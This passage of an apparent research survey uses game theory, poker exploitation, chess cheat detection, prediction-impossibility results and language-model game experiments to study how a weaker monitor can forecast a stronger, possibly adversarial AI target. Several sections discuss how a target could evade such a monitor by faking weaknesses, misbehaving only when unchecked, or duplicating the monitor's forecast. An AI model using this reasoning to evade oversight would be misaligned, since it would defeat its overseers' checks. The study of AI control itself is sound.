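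Another version sets p to n/(s + n) times the maximum, where n is the number of observations and s is a constant. With s = 1 and a maximum of 1, four observations give p = 0.8. In Bayesian terms, the data biased response assumes the least favourable prior worth at most s imaginary observations, whereas Southey and colleagues started from a single prior.

### Teaching a false model

Counting observations keeps a player from relying on too few of them, but an opponent can still supply many misleading ones. Tuomas Sandholm called this the "get taught and exploited" problem. The opponent fakes a weakness, waits for the player to start exploiting it, and then attacks the player's new strategy.

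Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player uses the equilibrium strategy for 100 rounds while counting the opponent's actions, then plays a best response to the totals. The opponent plays rock 50 times and paper and scissors 25 times each, which loses it nothing on average against equilibrium play. The player then switches to paper, and the opponent switches to scissors. Paper remains the best response to the totals for 13 rounds, and the player loses all of them. When rock becomes the best response, an opponent that has kept the same totals can predict the switch and play paper, winning again. The opponent can keep winning this way for as long as the player follows the totals.

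*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) addresses this problem by letting a player risk only what the opponent's mistakes have already given away. In Kuhn poker, for example, an opponent who calls a bet with the jack, the lowest card, is certain to lose another chip. The player can keep a running total of the value of such mistakes, risk up to that amount by departing from equilibrium, and still expect at least the equilibrium result over the whole match. The total has to count the expected value of the mistakes rather than the chips won, because a player can also win chips by luck. When a fold hides the opponent's card, the player has to assume the opponent held whichever card makes its play least mistaken.

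The rule never lets the player exploit an opponent's lean towards rock in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, because an equilibrium player gains nothing from the lean and the total stays at zero. The guarantee also covers the expected result of the whole match, not each hand. This is reasonable for chips, which a player can win back, but less reasonable for a monitor if one missed action could do more harm than its earlier successes can make up for.

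A fixed limit on expected loss per hand prevents a program from saving up for a large risk. Li and Huang's program computes the most that a new strategy could lose on average, and plays the strategy only if that figure is within the limit. This check doesn't use the opponent model, so a wrong model can reduce the program's winnings but can't push its expected loss past the limit. Guo proves that expected loss also stays within such a limit for any method of choosing among strategies that satisfy it, even against an opponent that adapts.

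Li and Huang tested their program against an opponent that first showed a major weakness and then played a best response to whatever the program did. With a limit of 0.15 chips per hand, the program lost an average of 0.009. Without the limit, it lost an average of 1.25, and more than 3 on some hands.

The limit and the wait for good evidence both reduce the program's winnings. Against 24 fixed opponents in Leduc, it earned an average of 0.209 chips per hand late in each match, compared with 1.169 for a player who knew each opponent's strategy. It profited from only 13 of them. Small departures from equilibrium spread over many decisions were especially hard to confirm. To establish that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time when the equilibrium rate is 10%, the program needs about a thousand observations of that type of situation, but an 800-hand match provides only tens. Of the 12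 opponents with such scattered weaknesses, the program acted against one after 800 hands and seven after 5,000.

These guarantees compare the player with an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for the largest poker games. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) therefore measures safety against the worst result the player could already get with their approximate strategy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that the usual standard is too strict, since even a strategy that doesn't try to exploit anyone may be exploitable.

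### When the opponent sees more

A monitor that is weaker than its target may fail to distinguish between situations that the target treats differently. Bard, Johanson and Bowling (2014), in *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings*, studied the closest equivalent in poker. Their programs sort cards into 5, 8 or 12 groups in each betting round and treat all hands in a group alike. The programs with 12 groups distinguish about 119 million situations, and those with 5 groups about 3.6 million. To compute a strategy, they also had to assume how finely the opponent distinguishes between situations.

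The table gives each strategy's average winnings against nine such programs and the most it could lose in the full game. The unit is a thousandth of a big blind per hand, which equals a millibet in this form of poker.

| Groups the player sees | Groups it assumes the opponent sees | Average winnings | Can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 19.0 | 436 |
| 12 | 12 | 15.8 | 289 |
| 5 | 5 | −16.2 | 317 |
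| 5 | 12 | −19.7 | 234 |
| 5 | Every hand | −37.6 | 122 |

The players with the coarser view lost on average, whatever they assumed, but assuming a sharper opponent made them much harder to exploit. A player with 5 groups that prepared for an opponent who could tell every hand apart had a smaller worst-case loss than a player with 12 groups that assumed its opponent was its equal. In ordinary play, though, it lost 29 per hand to the player with 5 groups that assumed an equal opponent. Bard and colleagues comment that a designer might care only about the worst case if it involved someone's injury or death. By that standard, the developer of a weak monitor should assume that the target notices more than the monitor does.

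The best level of detail for an opponent model depends on how much data there is. Bard and colleagues modelled an opponent that sorted situations into 8 groups and overvalued winning by 25%. They capped every response's worst-case loss in the simplified game at the same level. With 10,000 or 100,000 observed hands, the responses based on a 5-group model won the most, even though the model merged situations the opponent kept apart. Responses based on a model with the correct 8 groups caught up at a million hands and were ahead at ten million. Those based on a 12-group model did poorly throughout, because the model spread the data too thinly over distinctions the opponent didn't make.

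A coarse model can be the better choice when observations are scarce, but more data won't remove the errors caused by its coarseness. Suppose an opponent raises 90% of the time with one kind of hand and 10% with another, and the two are equally common. A model that groups them together will estimate 50% for both, however many hands it observes.

### A network that learns when to exploit

AlphaExploitem, the neural network that reads records of earlier hands, has no limit on its losses. Murgoci and colleagues trained it against weak players, strong players and earlier versions of itself so that it would learn when to depart from equilibrium play.

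When the researchers hid the records from the trained network, its winnings in Leduc fell by about half, from 1.10 to 0.54 big blinds per hand against the weak opponents it had trained against and from 1.16 to 0.52 against new ones. An equilibrium strategy won 0.41 and 0.53 against the same two groups. Best responses to each opponent would have averaged about 1.53 and 1.92, so with the records the network won roughly 72% of the maximum against familiar opponents and 60% against new ones.

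The network's results against an equilibrium player in Leduc approached break-even during training but never quite reached it. Murgoci and colleagues conclude that exploiting weak players did not make the network play worse against strong ones. However, almost all of their test opponents followed a fixed strategy, and an equilibrium player doesn't try to exploit anyone, so these results are weak evidence of how much the network could lose in the worst case.

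## Chess: predicting players of known strength and flagging play that does not fit

Both players in a chess game can see the whole board, so a predictor doesn't have to guess at hidden information. It can also learn from the games of other players of similar strength. A chess rating rises when a player wins and falls when they lose, and unexpected results change it more. On Lichess, a free online platform, the average rating in 2020 was 1525, and about 10% of players were above 2000. The international chess federation, FIDE, keeps separate ratings, and grandmasters typically have a FIDE rating above 2500.

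### Networks that predict human moves

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured how often programs predicted the move a person played. They sorted Lichess games into nine bands by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900. They left out the first five moves by each side, which players often memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left. Each band supplied about 500,000 positions.

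The researchers first tested two standard engines, which look for the best move rather than the one a player is most likely to make. Stockfish searches through possible continuations to a set depth, and Leela combines a search with a neural network trained on games against itself. The researchers then trained nine networks of Leela's type, called Maia, each on 12 million human games from one rating band. Each network predicts the move that a player in its band is most likely to make, without searching ahead.

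| Program | Highest accuracy | Band where it reached this |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, weakest version | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Each Maia network predicted moves best for players close to the band it had trained on and gradually worse for players further away. Maia 1900's accuracy fell from 52.9% on players in its own band to 46% on players rated 1100. The 46% was the lowest result for any Maia network across the nine bands, and it equalled the best result for any engine. All the programs tended to predict good moves more often than mistakes.

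A program that plays better than its target doesn't necessarily predict it better. Stockfish at depth 15 plays far better than anyone rated 1100, but it matched those players' moves only about 36% of the time. Stockfish at depth 5, though weaker, was an even worse predictor. Adding search to Maia, which normally makes such a network play better, reduced its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. Strength can help when a program knows nothing else about its target, since people often find the good moves. The strongest Leela predicted human moves much better than the weakest, but training on human choices helped more.

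A network that predicts weak players well may play better than they do. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the Maia network trained on 1100-rated players had a Lichess rating of 1487. This is probably because it always plays the most popular move. Suppose 40% of players find the right move in some position and the other 60% split evenly among six blunders. The right move is still the most popular, so the network always plays it, even though most players blunder.

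### Later networks and the missing clock

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared how well Maia and its successors predicted players' moves in the same 884,049 positions. The original Maia, using whichever network was closest to the player's rating, scored 51.6%. Maia-2, a single network that takes ratings as an input, scored 52.0%, and Allie, which reads the whole record of a game, scored 55.9%. The paper's own network, Maia-3, scored 57.1%, and its lead was larger for higher-rated players. GPT-3.5, a general language model that *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) notes was never intended to play chess, scored 53.7%.

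Nobody knows how close 57% is to the highest accuracy possible. Most positions after the opening occur only once, so researchers can't measure how often people choose each move in them. Some of the remaining errors come from information that the networks lack, such as the players' clocks, which Maia-3 doesn't have access to. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained a similar network that also takes both players' remaining time and recent pace as input. Under Maia-3's usual test rules, the new network scored 57.88% and Maia-3 scored 57.46%. On a fuller set that included very fast games and time trouble, the scores were 56.79% and 55.45%.

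The gap was almost five points when players had less than 5% of their time left. Maia-3 had not trained on such positions, which could explain some of the gap. But when Dziwniel and Lu gave their network clock readings from randomly chosen other positions, it lost most of its advantage.

The researchers also trained two smaller networks, one with the clock as an input and one without, that were otherwise nearly identical, and sampled moves from each one's predicted probabilities. In severe time trouble, people blundered on 11.6% of moves. The network with the clock blundered on 11.4% and the one without it on 9.5%. When the researchers changed the first network's clock input to show plenty of time, its blunder rate on the same boards fell to 9.0%. An observer relying on the network without a clock would see more blunders than predicted and might wrongly suspect that players who were short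 of time weren't trying.

Predictions can also improve with data on a particular player. *Matilda* (2026) reports that tuning Maia to one player added 4 to 5 percentage points of accuracy, but required at least 5,000 of that player's games. With about 1,000 games, the untuned network was often better. A newer method, Maia4All, starts from players whose habits the network has already learned and needs only about 20 games from a new player.

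### Weaker programs predicting stronger players

The closest chess analogy to a trusted monitor is a weak program predicting a stronger player. There is little direct evidence on this case, but some results are relevant.

Maia 1100 predicted 1900-rated players at least as well as Maia 1900 predicted 1100-rated players, since 46% was the lowest accuracy for any Maia network in the nine bands. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tested predictions of players rated up to 2500. Maia 1900 was less accurate on players above its band, but it still beat the best engines by 5 percentage points. A model trained on players somewhat weaker than the target can therefore predict the target's moves better than a model that is stronger than the target but has never trained on human games.

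The same researchers counted how often programs chose the same move in positions from human games. Maia 1100 agreed with the strongest Leela 57% of the time, and Maia 1900 did so 63% of the time. Among older versions of Leela, agreement with the strongest fell from 62% for the closest in strength to 28% for the weakest. Nobody had trained any of these programs to predict the strongest Leela, and agreement is the same in both directions, so these figures measure how similar the programs are more than how well one can predict the other.

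Monroe and colleagues trained a network to predict a strong engine's moves. It learned from games that a version of Leela had played against itself, and had to predict in a single pass the moves Leela chose after searching ahead. They note that the highest possible accuracy was well under 100%, because Leela's choices are partly random and some positions have several best moves. The trained network solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles without search. A program that can predict a strong player's moves can also play them, so training a weak monitor this way could make it strong, when its weakness was the reason its developers trusted it.

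### Predicting how often a player agrees with an engine

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, looks for chess players who secretly get help from an engine. He predicts how often an honest player of a given rating would choose the engine's preferred move, then checks whether the suspect chose it much more often.

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, describe the model behind it. Its inputs for each position are the engine's values for the legal moves and the move the player chose. Two further numbers depend on the player's rating. Sensitivity, s, measures how well the player notices small differences between moves, and a lower value is better. Consistency, c, measures how reliably the player avoids bad moves. If move i is worse than the best move by δᵢ, the model calculates

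yᵢ = exp(−(δᵢ/s)^c) and pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ),

where p₀ is the probability of the best move and all the probabilities add up to 1. Before this step, the model shrinks differences in value when one side is already well ahead or behind, because people then pay less attention to them.

Suppose an even position has only two legal moves, one about a third of a pawn worse than the other. With Regan and Haworth's fitted values, a player rated 2700 picks the better move 80% of the time and a player rated 1600 picks it 71% of the time. Adding up these probabilities over many positions gives the expected number of times a player picks the best move.

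The model estimated that players rated 2700 would agree with the engine's choice 56.2% of the time on average, and the actual rate was 56.3%. For players rated 1600, the estimate was 44.0% and the actual rate was 42.9%. Regan and Haworth had fitted the model to these same games, so this is a weaker test than predicting new ones. At the search depth they used, their engine probably played at about 2650 to 2700, no better than the strongest players in the data. Slides on the model, also titled *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, recommend an engine 200 to 400 points stronger than the players. But an engine about as strong as the best players was enough to estimate how often they would agree with it, though not to predict which moves they would choose.

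### From a prediction gap to a z-score

The z-score is the difference between the actual and expected results, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much honest results normally vary. For example, a player rated 2100 is expected to match the engine Stockfish 16 on about 50 of 100 moves, with a standard deviation of about 5 (Regan, 2025, *Arbiters Corner April 2025*). A player who matches it 65 times has a z-score of (65 − 50)/5 = 3. Honest players score that high or higher about once in 741 tests. Even a player rated 2800 is expected to match only 61 times.

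Regan uses this kind of calculation only for screening. The expected result comes from the average for the player's rating, so it can be too low if the player faced many easy decisions. A full test calculates the probabilities for the actual positions, which takes hours of computing per game. Suppose the model gives this player a 90% chance of finding the engine's move in 40 of the positions and a 40% chance in the other 60. The expected number of matches is then 60. If each choice is independent, the variance is 40 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 60 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 18, so the standard deviation is 4.2 and the z-score falls from 3 to 1.2. Successive moves aren't fully independent, because players follow plans, so *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) lowers z-scores by a further 10–15%.

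FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) combine three such tests. One counts matches with the engine's first choice, another also counts moves of equal value, and the third measures how much worse the player's moves were than the engine's on average. A combined score above 4.25 online, or 5.00 in person, creates a presumption of cheating, which the player has to rebut if FIDE brings a case. A score of 2.50 or more can support other evidence but isn't enough alone.

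Officials treat lower scores as a reason to look more closely. Regan advises them to watch a player with a screening z-score of 3, and to request the full test if a tournament leader scores above 4. Officials might dismiss a complaint about a player who scored below 2 unless there is more specific evidence. In a formal investigation, a panel of up to three people weighs the statistics alongside physical evidence, witness reports and sometimes a grandmaster's opinion. FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it is based only on a player doing better than their rating suggests.

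### Why most flags can be wrong

A player flagged for a z-score of 3 or more may well be honest, even though an honest player has only a 0.135% chance of scoring that high. Suppose officials test 100,000 players, of whom 100 are cheating, and the test detects 80% of the cheats. It flags 80 cheats and about 135 of the 99,900 honest players, so about 37% of the 215 flags are correct.

The prosecutor's fallacy here is to mistake the 0.135% for the chance that a flagged player is honest. *Kramnik vs Nakamura* (2024) finds the same mistake in an insinuation that one player's long winning streak was too unlikely to be honest. After accounting for how rare cheating is, the paper estimates a 99.6% chance that the player wasn't cheating.

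Raising the threshold removes most of the false flags but lets more cheats go undetected. The table is based on the assumption that cheats' scores vary as much as honest players' scores. Given that spread, detecting 80% of cheats at a threshold of 3 implies that their scores average 3.84.

| Threshold | Cheats flagged | Honest players flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 91 | 620 | 13% |
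| 3.00 | 80 | 135 | 37% |
| 4.25 | 34 | 1 | 97% |
| 5.00 | 12 | 0.03 | 99.8% |

The share of correct flags also depends on how common cheating is. Regan estimates that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 players cheat in person, compared with 1 in 50 to 1 in 100 online. If a threshold of 3 still caught 80% of cheaters, 6% of flags would be correct if 1 in 10,000 players cheated, and 92% if 1 in 50 did. This is why FIDE sets a higher threshold for in-person games.

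Further evidence changes the odds according to how much more often it turns up among cheats than among honest players. Suppose a search would find a hidden phone on half of the cheats but only 1% of honest players. Among the 215 flagged players, it would find phones on 40 cheats and one or two honest players, so about 97% of those with phones would be cheating. Among those without phones, 23% would be cheating, compared with 37% of all flagged players. Regan warns against counting irrelevant details that someone happened to notice, such as a suspect's green sneakers. With enough details to choose from, one can always find something unusual about an honest player.

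Testing more games also helps. If the 80 flagged cheats keep cheating and officials test a separate set of games, about 64 of them will score above 3 again, but on average only 0.2 of the 135 flagged honest players will. Checking the same player after every round and stopping at the first high score is less reliable, because each check is another chance for a false flag. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) proposes a test that keeps the overall risk of a false flag fixed however often officials check. The test also considers the timing of rises in a player's accuracy, which a single average ignores. In simulations, it detected 98% of blatant cheating but almost none of the subtlest.

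The calculation for repeated tests assumes that honest players score high only by luck. But an honest player with an outdated rating will keep scoring high, because the model predicts the play of someone weaker. During the pandemic, official ratings stayed frozen while many young players improved, so Regan had to estimate their true strength separately. More games would confirm that such a player is better than the rating suggests, but not show whether the cause was practice or an engine.

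## Matching pennies: predicting an agent that is predicting you

In matching pennies, two players each turn a penny to Heads or Tails, then reveal their coins at the same moment. Player A wins a dollar from player B if the coins match, and B wins a dollar from A if they differ. Players can gain an advantage only by predicting each other, whereas an honest chess player has no reason to care whether Regan's model predicts their moves.

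In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses Heads with probability one half, so even a player who knows the other's strategy can only guess the other's next choice. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young proved that in a slightly altered version of the game, two players who start away from equilibrium almost never both learn each other's strategies.

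### Why the players can't both predict well

Foster and Young's example replaces the dollars with snacks. If both coins show Heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show Tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows Heads and B shows Tails, A buys B a coke, and if A shows Tails and B shows Heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other values each snack. They play once a day, and in the simplest version each cares only about that day's result.

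Over the first ten days, B has alternated between Tails and Heads, ending with Heads. A expects Tails next and plans to match it. But if B is also a good predictor, B expects A to play Tails and switches to Heads, so A's prediction fails. If A anticipates the switch and plays Heads, B can anticipate that too and play Tails. For any pair of definite choices, one player would gain by switching. So if both predict well, at least one must be about to randomise.

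A rational player randomises only when both actions have the same expected value. Suppose B values a coke at 1.1 and chips at 1, and loses 1 whenever B has to buy something. If A plays Heads with probability p, B gets an average of 1 − 2p from Heads and 2.1p − 1 from Tails. These are equal only when p = 2/4.1, or about 0.488. If B predicts any other value of p, B should choose one action for certain.

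There are about a million possible records of ten days' play (4¹⁰), and each leads B to one forecast. But B could value a coke at any of infinitely many amounts, so the chance that the forecast exactly equals B's break-even point is zero. The same is true of A and of every later day, so on any given day at least one player is making a bad prediction.

### The theorem

Players who plan ahead might influence each other through patterns that involve no randomness, which could make them easier to predict. Foster and Young's theorem covers them too, under these conditions:

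- The game has two players with finitely many actions. It starts out zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, and every equilibrium gives every action a positive probability.
- Before play begins, chance adds a small random amount to each payoff, once. Both players know how these amounts are distributed, but each sees only its own payoffs.
- Both players are perfectly rational given their forecasts, and they value future rounds less than present ones, by any amount.
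- They forecast from observed actions alone, using any learning rule.

If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play doesn't settle near an equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of its forecasts, measured against the other player's true probabilities, falls to zero over time, so occasional bad forecasts don't count as failure.

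The proof assumes, for contradiction, that both players learn to predict each other. Eventually there would be a long stretch of rounds in which both forecasts were nearly correct. Each player can get about zero by tossing a fair coin, and their payoffs add up to about zero, so neither can expect much more than zero. If A were almost certain to play Heads in some round, B would foresee it and win nearly a full point, which is more than B can expect. Both players must therefore randomise in every round of the stretch. But then A must be indifferent between playing Heads throughout and playing Tails throughout, and almost no payoffs make these two options exactly equal.

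This argument relies heavily on perfect rationality. Players who tossed a coin whenever two actions were nearly equal in value would lose very little and could forecast each other's probabilities well. The theorem also shows only that at least one player fails to predict the other. The other player may predict very well, for example when it knows exactly how a simple learner will respond to its past choices.

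### Whether beliefs can include the truth

An earlier result seems to contradict the theorem. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) covers players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them by Bayes' rule. Their predictions become accurate in the long run if those beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually choose. A grain of truth in the beliefs is enough, meaning that each player gives the opponent's actual strategy some positive probability.

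Suppose B always alternates between Heads and Tails. A initially gives this strategy a 1% probability and a fair coin toss 99%. Each observed coin is twice as likely under the alternating strategy as under a fair toss, so the odds in favour of alternation double every round. After ten rounds they are 1,024 to 99, or about 91%. However long the game lasts, A's total log loss is at most 4.6 (−ln 0.01) higher than that of someone who knew B's strategy from the start.

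The two results are consistent because Foster and Young's players can't generally have a grain of truth in their beliefs. Nachbar had already shown in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) that in many repeated games, if players have suitably varied beliefs and choose their best responses, each will pick a strategy that the other was certain they wouldn't play.

In a small example from Nachbar's 1996 draft, each player in matching pennies assigns some probability to each of three strategies for the other player, which are always playing Heads, always playing Tails and tossing a fair coin. None of the three is a best response to these beliefs, because a player who discovers that the opponent always plays Heads should take advantage of it. One best response for A is to open with either Heads or Tails and then copy B's opening choice forever. One for B is to open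 with either and then play the opposite of A's opening choice forever.

Suppose A opens with Heads and B opens with Tails. From then on, both play Tails, so A predicts B perfectly and wins every round. After the second round, B has seen A play both Heads and Tails, which rules out the two constant strategies, so B is certain that A is tossing a coin. A thousand Tails in a row won't change that, since B considers no other explanation possible. Every choice seems equally good against a fair coin, so B has no reason to stop playing Tails.

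Adding more strategies to the list doesn't solve the problem. The best response to a longer list tends to be more complicated than anything on it, and if the list includes every strategy, the players can no longer learn to predict. Nachbar notes that no forecasting rule works against every opponent. For any rule, there is a possible opponent that plays Heads whenever the rule gives Heads a probability of 50% or less, and plays Tails otherwise. Against this opponent, the forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points in every round.

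Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that players should only need to be able to learn the courses of play that rational players would follow, not every possible course, as Nachbar requires. Under this weaker requirement, learning is possible in many coordination games, where both players gain by making compatible choices. The problem remains in matching pennies, where each player would lose by becoming predictable.

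### A monitor that only observes

In Foster and Young's example, A's forecast fails because A is about to act on it and B can anticipate the action. A monitor that only records its forecasts avoids this problem, as long as nothing the target sees depends on them. The monitor has no payoffs, so it doesn't need to be indifferent between actions or find a best response. Kalai and Lehrer's condition is also easier to meet, because the target's strategy no longer depends on the monitor's. The monitor still has to give the target's actual strategy some probability, which isn't guaranteed.

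Foster and Young point out that an observer may notice regularities even when the players can't predict each other. One example is fictitious play, in which each player assumes that the opponent's past frequencies will continue and chooses the best response to them. If both players initially lean slightly towards expecting Heads, A plays Heads once, Tails 5 times, Heads 9 times and Tails 13 times, while B's runs last 3, 7 and 11 rounds. Both players' forecasts gradually approach 50%, though neither player ever chooses at random. An observer who noticed that each player's runs get longer by four could predict almost every choice.

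A developer usually wants to use the forecasts, for example to block an action or send it for human review. If the target can see the result, the monitor becomes a player in the game. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven gives the example of an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The refusal reveals that the agent expects another accident, so the driver may take more care and prove the agent wrong. Scriven adds that a predictor that acts on secret information gives up later successes, so it should wait until the gain is very large. Waiting may be reasonable in a war or a card game, but a monitor that waits could let serious harm through.

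If a monitor can check only some of the target's actions, and the target wants to misbehave only when nobody is checking, their interaction is close to matching pennies, with the monitor trying to match. The monitor also doesn't know the target's payoffs, as in Foster and Young's theorem. The theorem's other conditions fit less well, because the harm from a missed action may be much greater than the target's gain, and language models aren't perfectly rational. A limit on expected loss, like those used in poker, holds even when the forecasts are wrong. A target with no hidden goal may have no reason to avoid prediction.

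### Duplicating the predictor's calculation

Scriven argues that a chooser can be unpredictable even to someone with full information. The chooser must care more about defeating the prediction than about which option it takes, know what information the predictor has, and have time to work out what that information implies. It can then calculate the prediction and do something else. Any prediction that follows from the information would therefore be false. True information cannot imply a false prediction, so if the information is all true, no prediction follows from it.

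The predictor can't solve this by reversing its forecast, because the chooser duplicates the final forecast, however the predictor arrived at it. When the chooser can duplicate the forecast and pick the other of two options, the predictor is wrong every time, whereas it would be right half the time if the chooser tossed a coin. Scriven argues that the chooser can also defeat predictions about frequencies. If the predictor expects the chooser to pick an option 70% of the time, the chooser can pick it 30% of the time.

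Scriven's conditions still allow the predictor to succeed if it has information that the chooser doesn't know about, at least until its successes give this away. If one predictor forecasts Heads and another forecasts Tails, a chooser with only those two options can't prove both wrong, but this doesn't tell an observer which forecast to trust.

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) considers a simpler case in which the predictor has to reveal its prediction. A box with two lights flashes red when it receives the prediction "green" and green when it receives "red". Extra computing power can't help the predictor, because the box always acts after receiving the prediction. In Scriven's version, the chooser has to work out the prediction for itself, so the outcome depends on how much each side can compute.

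In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson reply that Scriven's argument requires both sides to finish their calculations, which may be impossible. The more either side calculates, the more the other has to calculate to predict it. Suppose each side predicts the other by simulating it, and a simulation always takes more steps than the calculation it copies. Each side then needs more steps than the other, so they can't both have enough.

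If only the predictor finishes its reasoning, the chooser never learns the prediction and can't deliberately defeat it. If the predictor doesn't finish, it has to guess. Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor there could be a chooser it can't predict, but they reject Scriven's stronger conclusion that some chooser could defeat every possible predictor. Giving the chooser unlimited time doesn't establish that conclusion, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then neither might ever finish.

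A target more capable than its monitor might be able to duplicate the monitor's forecast if it knew the monitor's inputs and method, while the monitor couldn't do the same to the target. But a more capable target doesn't necessarily have more computation available for each decision. A developer could give the target little time and the monitor a lot, for instance by running the monitor many times. Keeping some of the monitor's information private would also remove one of Scriven's conditions. And if a random draw decides which actions to check, the target can't calculate the result, however capable it is.

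### Language models in hide-and-seek

The hide-and-seek game that Xie and colleagues published in October 2026 has the same structure as matching pennies. The seeker gains a point for choosing the same place as the hider and loses one otherwise. Three of the opponents were fairly simple. One chose at random with a fixed bias, another learned from its rewards, and a third, called win-stay/lose-shift, repeated its choice after a win and switched after a loss.

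The other three opponents used recursive reasoning, which means modelling a player that may be modelling them. Xie and colleagues label these opponents ToM, for theory of mind. ToM0 estimates how often the other player chooses each place. ToM1 models the other player as a ToM0 learner and works out what that player expects ToM1 to do. ToM2 can also model a player that reasons like ToM1. All six opponents follow known rules. For the recursive ones, the researchers could calculate both the true probability of the opponent's next action and what the opponent expected the language model to do. They separately scored the language models' payoffs, forecasts of the opponent's actions, and reports of the opponent's beliefs.

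In live play, each result was an average over 20 matches of 50 rounds. A player who tosses a fair coin scores zero on average against any opponent. The table shows the payoff per match for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes.

| Player | Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | ToM2 | −4.9 | −11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ToM2 | −13.5 | −14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ToM2 | −13.0 | −16.1 |
| 7B, trained on best replies | ToM2 | 2.3 | −1.2 |
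| 7B, trained on best replies | GPT-5.4 | 1.9 | −14.7 |
| 7B, after reinforcement learning | ToM2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 7B, after reinforcement learning | GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |
| 7B, after reinforcement learning | Win-stay/lose-shift | 38.3 | 33.4 |

Scores did not rise steadily with model size. Against ToM2, the 72B model chose the right action in only 37% of rounds as seeker and 34% as hider, so ToM2 was exploiting patterns in its play. Yet in one role, the same model averaged 48 of a possible 50 points against win-stay/lose-shift. Training raised the 7B model's score against ToM2 to roughly what random play would achieve, but the model still did badly in most of its matches against GPT-5.4.

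Xie and colleagues tested forecasts on recorded ten-round games, so the model was an observer whose forecasts couldn't affect play. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict the opponent's action probabilities, given the opponent's type and settings. On 60 new games, training reduced its mean squared error from 0.081 to 0.0099, compared with 0.059 for a constant forecast of 50%. The root mean squared error was about 10 percentage points for the trained model and about 24 for the constant forecast.

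The forecasts were much worse when the model had only the history. On another set of games, removing the description of the opponent raised the trained model's error from 0.012 to 0.052. The researchers then trained two versions further, one with the description in every example and the other with it in only half. On history alone, the first version's error was 0.049 and the second's was 0.034. The second version did better against ToM1 and ToM2 but worse against ToM0, and against ToM2 its lead over the constant forecast could have been due to chance. These results are more relevant to monitoring than the error of 0.0099, because a developer who could specify an untrusted model's type and settings this precisely would already know much of what the monitor was supposed to discover.

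Longer games also reduced the advantage of the model that knew the opponent's type. In 12 games of 30 rounds, its error from round 11 onwards was 0.028, compared with 0.034 from counting how often the opponent had chosen each place.

GPT-5.4 also had difficulty working out what kind of opponent it faced. When it had the opponent's exact rules, its forecasts were within a tenth of a percentage point of the true probability in 96% of 54 decisions. In 24 other games, where it had only the history, its forecast error was 0.064. When it was also asked to report the opponent's belief, the error was 0.059, a difference that could be due to chance. Its belief reports had an error of 0.027, about twice that of a constant guess. A separate predictor trained on similar games had a forecast error of 0.019 on the same histories, so the histories contained more useful information than GPT-5.4 used.

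In a test with six games, giving GPT-5.4 the opponent's true belief cut its forecast error from 0.043 to 0.015 and raised the share of its choices that were best responses from 67% to 96%. But the belief came from the opponent's own program, and a monitor can't normally read a target's beliefs so directly.

Only a few of the experiments tested forecasts in live play, where acting on them changes what the opponent does next. In one, a model trained to predict opponents' actual choices played against recursive opponents of higher order than ToM2, with a fixed rule turning its forecasts into actions. Its average payoff rose from −9.4 to 0.3, about break-even. In another, Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward accurate forecasts, then had the model play 120 live matches. Its choices followed from its forecasts more than 99% of the time, but the forecasts were less accurate than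 a constant forecast of 50%, with an error of 0.117 compared with 0.078. Xie and colleagues think the cause may be that the model trained on games collected before its own play changed, but they haven't tested this.

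## Simulated nuclear crises: forecasting an opponent that signals one thing and does another

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026), three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in a simulated crisis. Each player announced what it intended to do but was free to do something else. Its opponent could therefore learn from these announcements as well as from past choices, which are the only evidence players have in matching pennies. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

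The 21 games used seven scenarios. Nine games had no deadline and could last up to 40 turns. Their three scenarios were a test of an alliance and two contests between a rising power and a declining one. The other 12 games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. These games covered a race for minerals, fear of a first strike, a threat to the regime and a standoff over territory.

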